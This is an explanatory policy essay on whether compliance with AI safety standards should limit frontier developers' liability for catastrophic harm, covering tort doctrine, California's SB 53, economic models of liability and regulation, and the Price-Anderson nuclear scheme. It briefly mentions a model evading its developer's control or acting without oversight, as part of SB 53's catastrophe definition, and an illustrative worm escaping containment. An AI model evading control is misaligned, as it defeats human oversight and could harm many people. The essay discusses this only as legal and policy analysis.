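# Should Compliance with Safety Standards Limit AI Developers' Liability for Catastrophic Harm?

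## What a compliance shield is, and which AI harms count as catastrophic

A compliance shield is a legal rule that removes or reduces a company's civil liability, meaning what it owes to the people it has harmed, if the company proves that it met a safety standard. Lawyers call the shield a safe harbor when a statute creates it and sets conditions for entering and losing it. US law has given versions of this protection to nuclear plant operators, makers of anti-terrorism technology and companies that hold personal data. Since 2025, lawmakers in California and Illinois have proposed it for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

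*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a company whose researchers, while testing a new model, prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment, spreads to millions of machines and damages property around the world. In the original example, the company may be liable because it took too little care. Suppose also that the company had fully followed the recognized standard for such tests, that the damage came to $2 billion, and that the owners of the machines sue. Should proof that the company met the standard count in its defense, and if so, how much?

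### The legal terms

Under negligence, the default rule for accidents in US states, the owners must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that reasonable care means what a prudent developer would have done, which may be more than developers usually do. Gross negligence is an extreme departure from reasonable care, which Choi describes as "failure to use even slight care", though the exact test varies by state. A driver who glances at a phone may be negligent, while one who races through a school zone at night without headlights is probably grossly negligent.

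Strict liability applies however careful the defendant was. A company that stores explosives in a city, for example, is liable for the harm if they explode. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a court could conceivably class frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity too, but they add that courts rarely extend the list of such activities. Products liability, a separate body of law, mixes strict and negligence-like tests, and it is unsettled whether an AI model is a "product".

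An affirmative defense, such as self-defense in an assault case, is one that the defendant must raise and prove, and that defeats the claim even if the plaintiff's allegations are true. A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that the court accepts until the other side disproves it. For example, courts presume that a properly addressed letter arrived. A liability cap is a legal limit on how much the defendant pays, however great the harm.

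### What compliance can be worth

Suppose that without a shield, a jury would award the owners $2 billion in compensation and $1 billion in punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct.

At its weakest, compliance is only evidence of care. The company shows the jury its test records, the jury weighs them with everything else, and it may still award the full $3 billion. *The Effect of Safety Regulations on Product Defect Claims* (Soule, 2017) quotes a Georgia decision that calls compliance "a piece of the evidentiary puzzle". Pennsylvania excludes even this evidence when the claim is strict products liability. In one case there, a man fell through a collapsing scaffold, and the jurors asked whether the federal workplace safety agency inspects every product on the market. The trial judge told them to leave the agency out of their deliberations, and defense lawyers covered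 the certification stickers on the scaffold before the jurors examined it. The jury awarded $2.5 million. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the exclusion in *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023). The lead opinion reasoned that compliance bears on the maker's conduct, while strict liability concerns the product. Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance* calls the states that take this position "a decided minority".

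A rebuttable presumption gives the company more protection. Courts in Colorado and Utah presume that a compliant product is not defective, and the plaintiff has to rebut that presumption. How hard that is depends on details that, as Soule observes, statutes often omit. Some presumptions disappear once the plaintiff offers contrary evidence, while others remain and shift the burden of persuasion. In Texas, the plaintiff can rebut the presumption by proving either that the standard was inadequate to protect the public or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information when the agency judged the standard adequate. If the worm's victims rebut the presumption, the company could be liable for the $3 billion.

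Ohio and Tennessee have statutes that bar punitive damages when a product complied with safety regulations. Under such a rule, the worm's victims could collect at most $2 billion. Ranking this rule above a presumption is a rough judgment, since a presumption can defeat the whole claim. But good evidence of carelessness overcomes a presumption, and it does not by itself restore punitive damages barred by statute.

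A cap reduces compensation itself. Under a $500 million cap, the owners collect 25 cents for each dollar they lost. The same cap would not help the company in a $10 million accident, so a cap that looks modest in ordinary litigation can provide near-immunity in a catastrophe.

With full immunity, the owners collect nothing. A statute can grant this immunity through an affirmative defense, which requires the company to prove that it complied and leaves victims no claim once it does. Soule calls complete bars to liability rare. Among his examples, the Idaho Supreme Court barred a claim over flammable clothing that met the federal flammability rule, and the US Supreme Court barred claims over the safety of a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration had approved before sale. The agency had examined that particular device, but no agency examines individual AI models under the standards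 that developers can now follow.

### The ordinary US rule

Without a special statute, American courts mostly give compliance the weakest of these effects. The classic authority on industry practice is Judge Learned Hand's Second Circuit opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey. A weather broadcast the evening before would have sent them to shelter, but the owner had supplied no radio receivers and the masters' private sets were broken. Only one line of coastal carriers equipped its tugs with receivers, so the owner could argue that it had followed the usual practice. It still lost the case. Hand wrote that usual practice is often a fair measure of prudence, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged", and courts must ultimately decide what care requires. He did not need to go that far, because he also found that the trade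 had no settled custom, since some tugs had sets and others did not. Choi applies the broader rule to AI. Meeting industry standards is not enough if the entire industry lags, though the law would not expect a developer to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice.

The usual reference on government standards is section 4(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners whose work many courts follow. A court may consider a product's compliance with a safety statute or regulation, but compliance "does not preclude as a matter of law a finding of product defect". Under section 4(a), however, a product that violates such a rule is defective as to the risks the rule addresses. The official comment explains that compliance and violation are treated differently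 because most safety regulations set only minimum requirements. Soule writes that plaintiffs can challenge the standard itself by proving that industry diluted it, that the manufacturer kept data from the agency or that the rule is out of date. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), compliance still does not preclude a finding of negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe the position as "necessary, but not sufficient", and they accept that a legislature is entitled to change it, as a compliance shield does.

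The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It likewise makes compliance with safety requirements one factor in judging whether a product is defective. Compliance excuses the producer only where the legal requirements themselves caused the defect.

### What a frontier developer can comply with

A shield is only as good as the standard behind it. As 2026 draws to a close, a frontier developer has these to choose from:

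| Standard | Who writes it | Who checks it | Does it set a measurable level of safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework under California's SB 53 | The developer | No mandatory outside auditor; the state receives reports and can seek penalties | Only the levels the developer sets for itself |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Independent experts whom the European Commission's AI Office appointed | The AI Office | No common level; each developer defines its own risk tiers |
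| AI Risk Management Framework | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency | Nobody; use is voluntary | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Committees of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC | Private auditors, who issue certificates | No; it covers how a company manages AI |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*) and applies to about five to eight companies (Brookings, *What Is California's AI Safety Law*). Each large developer must write, implement and publish a framework that describes its approach to incorporating national and international standards and industry best practice (bill digest, reproduced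 by CalMatters). The developer must also update the framework every year, send its assessments of catastrophic risk to the state (ZwillGen, 2025), and report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services (California Legislature's analysis).

These duties are enforceable, unlike the voluntary promises that came before. However, SB 53 gives no protection from civil suits, and would be an awkward basis for a shield because each company writes the standard it must meet. Two companies could both comply while one tolerated ten times the risk of the other.

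The NIST framework has a different weakness. Choi points out that it lists broad principles such as safety, resilience and fairness, leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment", and acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". A developer and its critics could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the developer had met it. In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues nevertheless argue that the framework already has legal force, because courts judge negligence by reasonable practice and can use a voluntary framework to decide what that is. The argument is sound as doctrine, but courts have hardly tested it. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models.

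Outside checks help only to the extent that they check something that matters. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has procedures for managing AI risk, but a company could hold one and still release a model that helps someone build a weapon. Developers that sign the EU code can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, but the code does not settle what they owe victims. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), a US government report, listed how best practices interact with later liability among the open questions. Few commenters to the agency discussed safe harbors, and some of those who did doubted that AI companies should have them. One commenter, The Future Society, warned of "liability-washing", in which companies commission audits to escape liability.

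### The catastrophic threshold

SB 53 also has the most useful definition of catastrophe now in force. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Brookings's summary mentions deaths but not injuries, though 51 serious injuries are enough under the statute. A 2026 Illinois bill sets the threshold at 100 people.

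According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the harm must not only be large enough but also arise from a single incident in which the model did one of several listed things. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists these as helping to create or release chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control. Goodwin also notes exclusions for publicly accessible information, lawful federal activity and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

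The worm described at the start of this section would qualify if the harm came from one incident and the model either acted without meaningful oversight or escaped its developer's control. It is less clear whether the worm would qualify if the researchers directed every step. Ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each would total $2 billion but would not count, because they are not one incident. On a plain reading, sixty deaths from a dam failure would not count either if the dam failed because engineers relied on a model's bad calculation. In SB 53, these limits only determine what a developer must plan for and report. If a legislature used the same limits in a liability shield, they would determine which victims could sue.

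### Why catastrophes strain liability law

Liability works best when accidents are frequent, moderate in size and caused by firms that can pay. A frontier AI catastrophe would probably be rare, very large and caused by a company that could not pay for the harm. Courts cannot collect more than a company has, so van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that damages cannot give it a financial reason to avoid harms larger than that. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because "enormous" liability seems unfair. Choi's account of negligence notes that courts often dismiss claims for purely economic loss, such as lost profits. A cyberattack that shut thousands of businesses without damaging anything physical might therefore leave most of them without compensation. Kierans and colleagues consider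 nuclear power the closest parallel, since the possible harm there also exceeds what any industry could compensate.

Courts also develop the law more slowly when harms are rare. They hear thousands of car crash cases, and each verdict adds a little to what drivers and manufacturers know about reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that tort law develops only as fast as cases arrive, that most viable claims settle before judgment, and that a final judgment can take years or even decades. Catastrophes may produce almost no cases. Hand could compare the two tugs that lost their barges with four other tows that had taken shelter before the gale, but a court facing the first AI disaster might have no such comparison.

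The scarcity of data makes it hard to judge the standard itself. If five companies each ran an independent 18 percent risk of disaster every year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of three years, or fifteen company-years, without a disaster (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05). At a yearly risk of 1 percent the chance of a clean record is 86 percent, and at 0.1 percent it is 98.5 percent. A standard that cut the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would therefore probably leave the same clean record as a standard that did nothing. Insurers pricing the risk would face the same problem, as would legislatures deciding whether compliance justified protecting a developer from liability.

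## What economic theory says about combining safety rules with liability

Whether a compliant developer deserves protection depends partly on what the threat of a lawsuit adds once a safety standard exists. Economists have modeled this question since the early 1980s. Several of their models show that liability and regulation control risk better together than either does alone. They also show that under some conditions liability adds nothing or makes things worse, in which case protecting compliant developers from liability would do little harm or even help.

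In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that favor either liability or regulation. By regulation he means rules that a firm must satisfy before anything goes wrong. Examples in his companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), show how the factors work.

In everyday accidents, the choice between liability and safety rules depends mostly on who knows more about the risk. A homeowner who cuts down a tree knows far better than any agency whether it might land on the neighbor's garage, so it makes sense to let the homeowner decide and pay for mistakes. A health agency may know better than a factory how a chemical causes cancer, and a rule then works better. Liability is weaker when an accident, such as a hotel fire or a dam collapse, can do more damage than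 the owner can pay for. It is also weaker when victims do not sue, perhaps because they cannot tell whether a lung cancer came from the workplace, medical x-rays or natural causes. Administrative cost usually favors liability, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors also have to check firms that would never have had one.

For frontier AI these factors conflict. Two of them favor liability, because a developer usually knows more about its own model than any agency does, and courts will seldom have to act if catastrophes are rare. But a developer might be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and some victims of AI would never sue. For example, Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, where the victim may never learn that AI was involved. For catastrophes, inability to pay is probably the more serious problem, because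 governments would investigate them much more thoroughly than a stolen password.

### How liability adds to a standard

Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) covers every factor except administrative cost. Spending x on care lowers a firm's probability of an accident, p(x), with diminishing returns. Firms differ in the harm, h, that an accident would cause. Each firm knows its own h, while the regulator knows only how h varies across firms. All firms are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average costs. They have the same assets, y, and victims sue each with the same probability, q.

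The ideal level of care minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) · h

A firm that faces strict liability and no regulation minimizes a different sum:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here min(h, y) is the lower of the harm and the firm's assets. The firm pays nothing when nobody sues, and it never pays more than it owns. It therefore spends too little on care unless victims always sue and it can pay in full, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Shavell notes that a negligence rule would change the details but leave the general result much the same.

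Regulation alone also fails because a regulator who cannot observe each firm's h has to set one standard for everybody. The best single standard is the level of care that suits a firm of average risk, so safer firms take more care than they should and more dangerous firms take too little.

When safety standards and liability both apply, each firm takes the care that the standard requires or the care that liability makes worthwhile, whichever is greater. The more dangerous firms exceed the standard because they expect to pay more in damages. Because liability restrains these firms, the regulator can lower the standard and spare the safest firms some needless expense. Shavell proves that the best standard is lower than it would be without liability, as long as liability is not too weak.

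In his numerical example, an accident causes between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. Under regulation alone, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. If firms have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90 percent of the time, the best standard falls to $70, and every firm that would cause more than about $13,000 of harm exceeds it voluntarily. If firms have $60,000 in assets and victims sue half the time, liability is too weak to make any firm spend more than $86.12, so the best standard stays at that level.

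Shavell did not calculate the effect of a shield, but his formulas can be used to do so. If a legislature exempts every firm that meets the $70 standard from liability, no firm has a financial reason to spend more on care, so they all spend $70. Average expected harm per firm rises from about $11 to about $50, and the total cost of care and harm rises from about $95 to about $120. For the most dangerous firms, the probability of an accident rises from 1 in 7,200 to 1 in 1,100. If the legislature also raises the standard to $86.12, the total cost falls to about $96, but the most dangerous firms still have a 1 in 5,500 chance of an accident.

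In this example, a shield does little damage if the regulator raises the standard to the level it would choose without liability, but a great deal if the standard was only meant as a minimum. Today's AI standards are minimums at best, so attaching a full shield to one of them would be like keeping the $70 standard while removing the liability that justified it.

Shavell thought the ordinary American rule on compliance roughly fitted his model. He warned against reading too much into the fit, because interest groups also shape the law.

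He also extended the model to cases where the regulator knows something about the risk that firms do not. If firms underestimate the danger, liability cannot correct them, because they respond only to the damages they expect. The best standard is then stricter, and if the gap in knowledge is large enough, it is so strict that liability adds nothing. Something similar could happen with AI if an intelligence agency learned that terrorists using a model were much closer to building a biological weapon than the model's developer believed. The developer would not take precautions against a lawsuit it had no reason to foresee, but a rule could require those precautions.

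### What a shield changes when a developer cannot pay

A developer could meet the recognized standard and still have a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. Suppose an extra measure, which the standard does not require, would halve that chance. The measure would prevent an expected $50 million of harm a year (0.05 percent of $100 billion), so it is worth taking if it costs less than that per year.

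The developer has $20 billion in assets and cannot pay more than that in damages. Under Shavell's formula, if victims always sue, the measure saves the developer only $10 million a year in expected damages (0.05 percent of $20 billion). If the measure costs $6 million, the developer will take it unless the developer has a full liability shield. If the measure costs $30 million, the developer will skip it with or without a shield, although society would gain $20 million a year from the measure.

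A supporter of shields can fairly say that liability gives developers no incentive to take safety measures in four-fifths of the cost range between zero and $50 million. A critic can answer that the measures developers would skip under a shield are the ones that prevent the most harm per dollar. Each dollar spent on the $6 million measure, for example, prevents more than eight dollars of expected harm.

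Weaker protection from liability preserves more of a developer's incentive to invest in safety. If a presumption of reasonable care halved the victims' chance of winning, the measure would still be worth $5 million a year to the developer. With a liability cap of $500 million, it would be worth only $250,000.

The result depends on the developer's size. Investors in 2026 value the largest developers at well over $100 billion, so suppose instead that the developer has $300 billion in assets. It could then pay for the whole disaster, and the measure would be worth $50 million a year to both the developer and society. Liability alone would give it enough incentive to take every worthwhile measure, and a full shield would remove that incentive.

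Now suppose the disaster would cost $5 trillion, which no company could pay. The measure would then be worth $2.5 billion a year to society but only $150 million a year to the developer with $300 billion.

| Developer's assets | Harm | Value of the measure to society, per year | Value to the developer without a shield, per year | Worthwhile measures that a full shield loses | Worthwhile measures skipped with or without a shield |
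|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $100 billion | $50 million | $10 million | Those under $10 million | Those from $10 million to $50 million |
| $300 billion | $100 billion | $50 million | $50 million | Those under $50 million | None |
| $300 billion | $5 trillion | $2.5 billion | $150 million | Those under $150 million | Those from $150 million to $2.5 billion |

The argument that a liability shield has no downside because developers could never pay for a catastrophe anyway is therefore strongest for small developers and enormous harms, and weakest for a rich developer and a disaster in the tens of billions of dollars. Even in the $5 trillion case, a full shield removes the reason to take safety measures costing up to $150 million a year. But liability covers only 6 percent of the range of worthwhile safety spending in that case, so the strictness of the standard matters much more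 than whether compliance is a defense. Insurance pools and punitive damages for uninsurable risk are meant to close the gap that liability leaves.

A developer's valuation is also a poor guide to what victims could collect, because it reflects expected future profits, and a disaster serious enough to produce a $100 billion judgment would probably destroy much of that value. If a developer valued at $300 billion could pay only $60 billion after the disaster, the measure would be worth $30 million a year to the developer.

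### When uncertain liability makes firms too careful

The calculations so far assume that the developer pays whenever it causes harm. Under negligence, it may not have to pay, and nobody yet knows how much care courts will require of a frontier developer. Supporters of liability shields argue that this uncertainty is harmful. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) works out when that is true.

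Their firms are risk-neutral, identical and able to pay. Each one chooses a level of risk, r, without knowing exactly how much risk a court will later allow. A railroad, for example, decides how much to spend on preventing the sparks that set fire to farmers' fields. L(r) is the expected harm at that level of risk, and F(r) is the probability that a court finds it excessive. If a careless firm pays for all the harm, its incentive to add a little more risk at the ideal level is

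[1 − F(r)] · L′(r) − F′(r) · L(r)

where the prime marks mean "rate of increase". The first term is the part of the added harm that the firm expects not to pay for, because the court might find it careful enough. It encourages too much risk. The second term is the added chance of having to pay for everything, which encourages too much caution. The firm takes too little care if the first term is larger, and too much if the second is larger. Calfee and Craswell show that too much care can be likely even when courts are right on average and err equally in both directions.

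Because the total harm, L(r), appears in the second term, a large enough expected harm makes a firm too cautious, all else equal. This is the best theoretical reason to think a shield might be more useful for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents.

Suppose a developer can pay for a $100 billion disaster and has a 0.1 percent chance of causing one each year. Courts are 50 percent likely to find its current precautions inadequate. For $30 million a year, it could add an elaborate review process that prevents only $5 million of expected harm but lowers the chance of an adverse finding to 10 percent. Its expected damages would fall from $50 million to $9.5 million a year, so it adds the process, even though society then spends $30 million to prevent $5 million of harm. A liability shield with a clear list of sufficient precautions would avoid this waste.

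The result reverses when a developer cannot pay the full damages. If the same developer has only $20 billion, the review process reduces its expected damages from $10 million to $1.9 million, so the developer no longer buys it. Developers that could not pay for a catastrophe also have less reason to be overly cautious about one. A supporter of a catastrophic-harm shield therefore cannot rely fully on both the argument that liability makes developers overly cautious and the argument that they could never pay anyway.

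The result also depends on how courts calculate damages. If a careless firm pays only for the extra harm that its carelessness caused, Calfee and Craswell find that uncertainty can only produce too little care. They note that courts often limit damages this way when they know exactly what harm a careful defendant would have caused, but when they can only estimate that harm, they sometimes hold a negligent defendant liable for every resulting accident. Under liability for every accident, suppose a court would certainly find the developer in the earlier example careless without the extra measure and careful with it. The measure would then save the developer its whole expected payment of $20 million a year (0.1 percent of $20 billion), not $10 million, and a full shield would remove the incentive to take measures costing up to $20 million.

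Calfee and Craswell propose changing either the damages or the standard that courts apply, rather than granting immunity. They show that where full damages would cause too much caution, courts should award some fraction of the harm. The equivalent in AI policy would be closer to a partial reduction in damages than to a complete defense.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, build on this work and ask how a safety standard could help. They find that firms take too much care when they are slightly uncertain about what courts will require, and too little when they are very uncertain. A firm that knows roughly what courts will require can greatly improve its chances in court by taking a little more care. If it has little idea what they will require, a little more care barely changes those chances. Their example of slight uncertainty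 is car accidents, and their example of great uncertainty is genetic engineering, then a new technology. Frontier AI today resembles genetic engineering in 1987 much more than it resembles driving, so on their theory the lack of precedent is more likely to make developers careless than overcautious.

In Kolstad and colleagues' model, a safety standard helps because it sets a floor. Firms know that no court will accept less care than the standard requires, so they expect courts to demand more care than they otherwise would, and they always respond by taking more. This corrects firms that would otherwise be too careless but makes overcautious firms even more cautious. The best floor is below the ideal level of care, as in Shavell's model, but for a different reason. Shavell's result depends on some firms being unable to pay damages or escaping suit, whereas Kolstad and colleagues assume that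 neither happens and that the regulator enforces its standard perfectly.

Compliance is not a defense in their model. If it were, a firm that met the standard would face no further liability, so it would take only the required care. That would be ideal if the regulator had set the standard at the ideal level, and it would eliminate excess caution, which a minimum standard alone cannot do. But the level of care would then depend entirely on the regulator. If the standard required 60 percent of the ideal care, firms would take only 60 percent, even those that would have done more under ordinary negligence law.

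### Firms that never start

Uncertain liability can also discourage firms from entering a market, even if they would have been careful. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) make the most developed case for a safe harbor on this ground in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*.

In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, some firms are safe and need no extra precautions, while others are unsafe and ought to take them. Courts sometimes mistake safe firms for unsafe ones. Firms also capture only part of the value they create, and the government cannot make up the difference with subsidies. For example, other researchers learn from a drug company's discoveries. Some safe firms that would benefit the public therefore stay out of the market, because they might lose a lawsuit they should have won. Regulators also make mistakes in the model, but they can help by examining each firm before it operates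 and limiting the liability of those they judge safe.

If firms capture all the value they create, there is no case for regulation, because strict liability for the full harm leads to the right amount of both care and activity. If the regulator can't distinguish safe firms from unsafe ones well enough, the best system gives every firm the same liability, whether or not the regulator judges the firm safe.

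How much protection approval should give a firm depends on whether the unsafe firms that the regulator approves by mistake do more good than harm. If they do more good than harm even when they take no precautions, approval should bring full immunity from liability. If they do more harm than good, approval should only reduce damages, to an amount that still discourages some unsafe firms without driving away safe ones. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that full protection might suit vaccines but not airplanes.

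Full immunity is harder to justify by this test as the possible harm grows. Suppose an unsafe developer that takes no precautions has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, full immunity makes sense only if the developer's work is worth more than $1 billion a year to the public. If it would cost $5 trillion, the work has to be worth more than $50 billion a year. Some developers' work might be worth more than $1 billion a year to the public, but far fewer developers would exceed $50 billion.

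The model also helps estimate how many useful developers lawsuits would drive away. Suppose a safe developer has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and courts wrongly blame safe developers 20 percent of the time. If the developer could pay in full, its expected damages would be $20 million a year. A company with billions in revenue would be unlikely to close over that, but a university spinoff or a small open-source developer might. However, a small developer with $1 billion in assets could not pay $100 billion, so its expected damages would be only $200,000 a year. Schwartzstein and Shleifer set this judgment-proof problem aside, arguing that regulated firms are often large and insured. Including it weakens their case for a shield where the harm far exceeds what developers own.

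The model's safe harbor also requires more from the regulator than current AI standards do. The regulator examines each firm before approving it, and the safe harbor protects only firms the regulator judges safe. A framework that a developer writes for itself, as under California's SB 53, does not separate safe developers from unsafe ones.

Legal uncertainty can harm firms even when it doesn't change their behavior. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov argue that greater uncertainty makes a regulator more likely to reject a firm's efforts to comply, and that the firm gains nothing when those efforts exceed what the law requires. They summarized their main condition on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2017, writing that uncertainty harms firms when larger violations are more likely to attract enforcement.

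Baker and Raskolnikov think this explains why large companies sometimes accept less favorable rules as long as the rules are clear. If they are right, a legislature could offer developers a liability shield in return for a much stricter standard than they would otherwise accept. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, adds that firms tend to take more compliant positions when they face less uncertainty. Neither effect requires full immunity, because a clear standard with a rebuttable presumption also reduces uncertainty, though by less.

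### What the models leave out

Lawsuits produce information as well as transferring money, but these models include only the transfer. American plaintiffs can usually demand a company's internal documents and question its employees under oath, and what they learn can reach regulators, other victims and competitors who face the same hazard. In Shavell's model, the regulator learns nothing from accidents, so a shield causes no loss of information. In practice, a shield that ended a case once the developer produced a certificate could keep the cause of a disaster out of court. A shield that required the developer to prove actual compliance at trial would preserve more of the information a lawsuit produces.

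The models also cover only a single choice from a fixed set of precautions. AI safety methods change quickly, and a developer may discover a better test the month after a standard appears. Liability gives the developer a reason to use the new test immediately, just as it gave the owner of the two tugs a reason to buy radios before the rest of the trade did. A full shield removes that reason until somebody revises the standard. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that regulators have to update their rules in advance to keep up with the technology, while courts can decide what care was adequate after the harm. Partly for this reason, they urge legislatures to be careful about granting shields.

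In Shavell's model, each firm knows better than the standard-setter how much harm it could cause, but the model leaves out how firms might use such knowledge to influence the standard. A standards committee is likely to consult the developers who know which tests their models would fail. A liability shield makes a weak standard more valuable to these developers. If one of them persuades the committee to drop an expensive test, it saves the cost of the test, and the shield also protects it from having to explain to a jury why it skipped the test. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect industry to influence an agency more easily than many separate courts, but they add that rich developers might influence both.

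Another omitted factor strengthens the case for shields. A disaster would cost a developer customers, employees and perhaps its permission to operate, whether or not victims could sue. Suppose that a developer worth $300 billion would lose half its value this way. A measure that halves a 0.1 percent yearly risk of disaster would then be worth $75 million a year to its owners even under a full shield, which is more than the $50 million a year it is worth to society when the harm is $100 billion. The richest developers may therefore have strong reasons to prevent visible disasters even if they cannot be sued. These reasons are weaker if the public cannot trace the disaster to a particular developer, or if the developer is already close to failure. They are also far too small when the harm is $5 trillion, because the measure is then worth $2.5 billion a year to society.

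None of these economists measured how a real liability shield affected product safety. Their results are proofs and illustrations with invented numbers, and the size of the effect depends on quantities that nobody has estimated for AI, such as the chance that a court would wrongly blame a careful developer. Kierans and colleagues argue from one example, the cap on nuclear operators' liability, that caps can encourage companies to adopt rigorous standards voluntarily, but they do not compare adoption with and without a cap.

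Disasters are too rare for researchers to measure directly how a shield affects the risk of an AI catastrophe. They could instead compare safety spending or minor accidents for products whose makers gained a shield with those for similar products whose makers did not. They would need to be careful in applying the results to catastrophes, because a shield changes a firm's incentives differently there. Firms can usually pay for minor accidents, so a shield removes most of their reason to prevent them. When the damage from a catastrophe would far exceed what a firm owns, much of that reason is missing even without a shield.

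## Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act limits how much the American nuclear industry has to pay the public after an accident, even a catastrophic one, and settles in advance where the money will come from. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recounts that the federal government wanted private companies to build reactors in the 1950s, but electric utilities largely refused without affordable insurance. The American Nuclear Society, a professional association, adds that many equipment suppliers would probably have stayed out too. Congress responded with the Act, which became law on September 2, 1957.

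A company licensed to run a reactor gets the Act's liability cap without having to prove after an accident that it followed the safety rules. Judges did make compliance a defense in some nuclear cases, but that defense does not extend to the worst accidents.

### Who pays after an accident

Suppose an accident at one reactor causes $5 billion of harm to the public. The reactor's owner is liable for all of it, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. The money comes from two sources, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's July 2025 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

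Private insurance pays the first $500 million. Every reactor site must carry that much, and the only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. In 2025 its average annual premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million.

The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme would pay the remaining $4.5 billion in equal shares of about $47 million per reactor, whether or not they were involved in the accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that no owner must pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so the collection would take almost two years.

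If the accident instead caused $20 billion of harm, the shared payments would reach their maximum of about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5 percent surcharge. Together with the site's insurance, they would total about $16.3 billion. Nobody in the industry would owe the remaining $3.7 billion. Congress has promised to consider further relief, but the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

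From 1959 to 1982 the liability cap was only $560 million, according to *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020). It now changes with inflation, the number of reactors and the amount of insurance available. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme by 40 years, so new reactors can join until December 31, 2065. Reactors already in it keep their coverage for as long as they operate.

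The largest test of the Act so far was the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. They paid about $71 million in all, including litigation costs, out of $140 million in available coverage. No accident has triggered the shared payments, so the part of the scheme meant for catastrophes remains untested, as does Congress's promise.

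### When meeting the federal limits defeats a claim

After an accident with a severe release of radiation, which the Act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators must give up most of their legal defenses. The result is close to strict liability (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*), so proving that they met every federal safety rule would not help them. Nuclear operators therefore have a liability cap but no compliance defense in the accidents that most resemble an AI catastrophe.

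In smaller accidents fault still matters, and courts have differed widely on how much weight to give compliance. Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a federally licensed plutonium plant in Oklahoma. Plutonium from the plant contaminated her and her property. After she died in an unrelated car accident, her estate sued the operator, Kerr-McGee, under Oklahoma law. The jury awarded compensation, plus punitive damages that the legal database Casemine puts at $10 million. A federal appeals court threw out the punitive damages. It reasoned that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had broad powers to punish unsafe practices, so even a violation of federal rules could not support such an award.

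The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling five to four in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1984). The majority found that Congress, when it passed and amended the Price-Anderson Act, had assumed that injured people could still use state-law remedies, even though states cannot regulate nuclear safety. An Oklahoma jury could therefore award punitive damages against the company for how it handled plutonium.

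In 1988, Congress replaced these state claims with a single federal one, the "public liability action". Courts still borrow state law for many questions, but they have generally taken the duty of care from federal radiation rules. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission litigation report (1994) describes an appeals court decision in favor of the utility Commonwealth Edison. The court held that the commission's regulations were the "sole measure" of the utility's duty and upheld a judgment for it that had been entered without a trial. On that reading, an operator that stays within the federal limits has met its duty of care, and a jury does not decide whether it should have done more.

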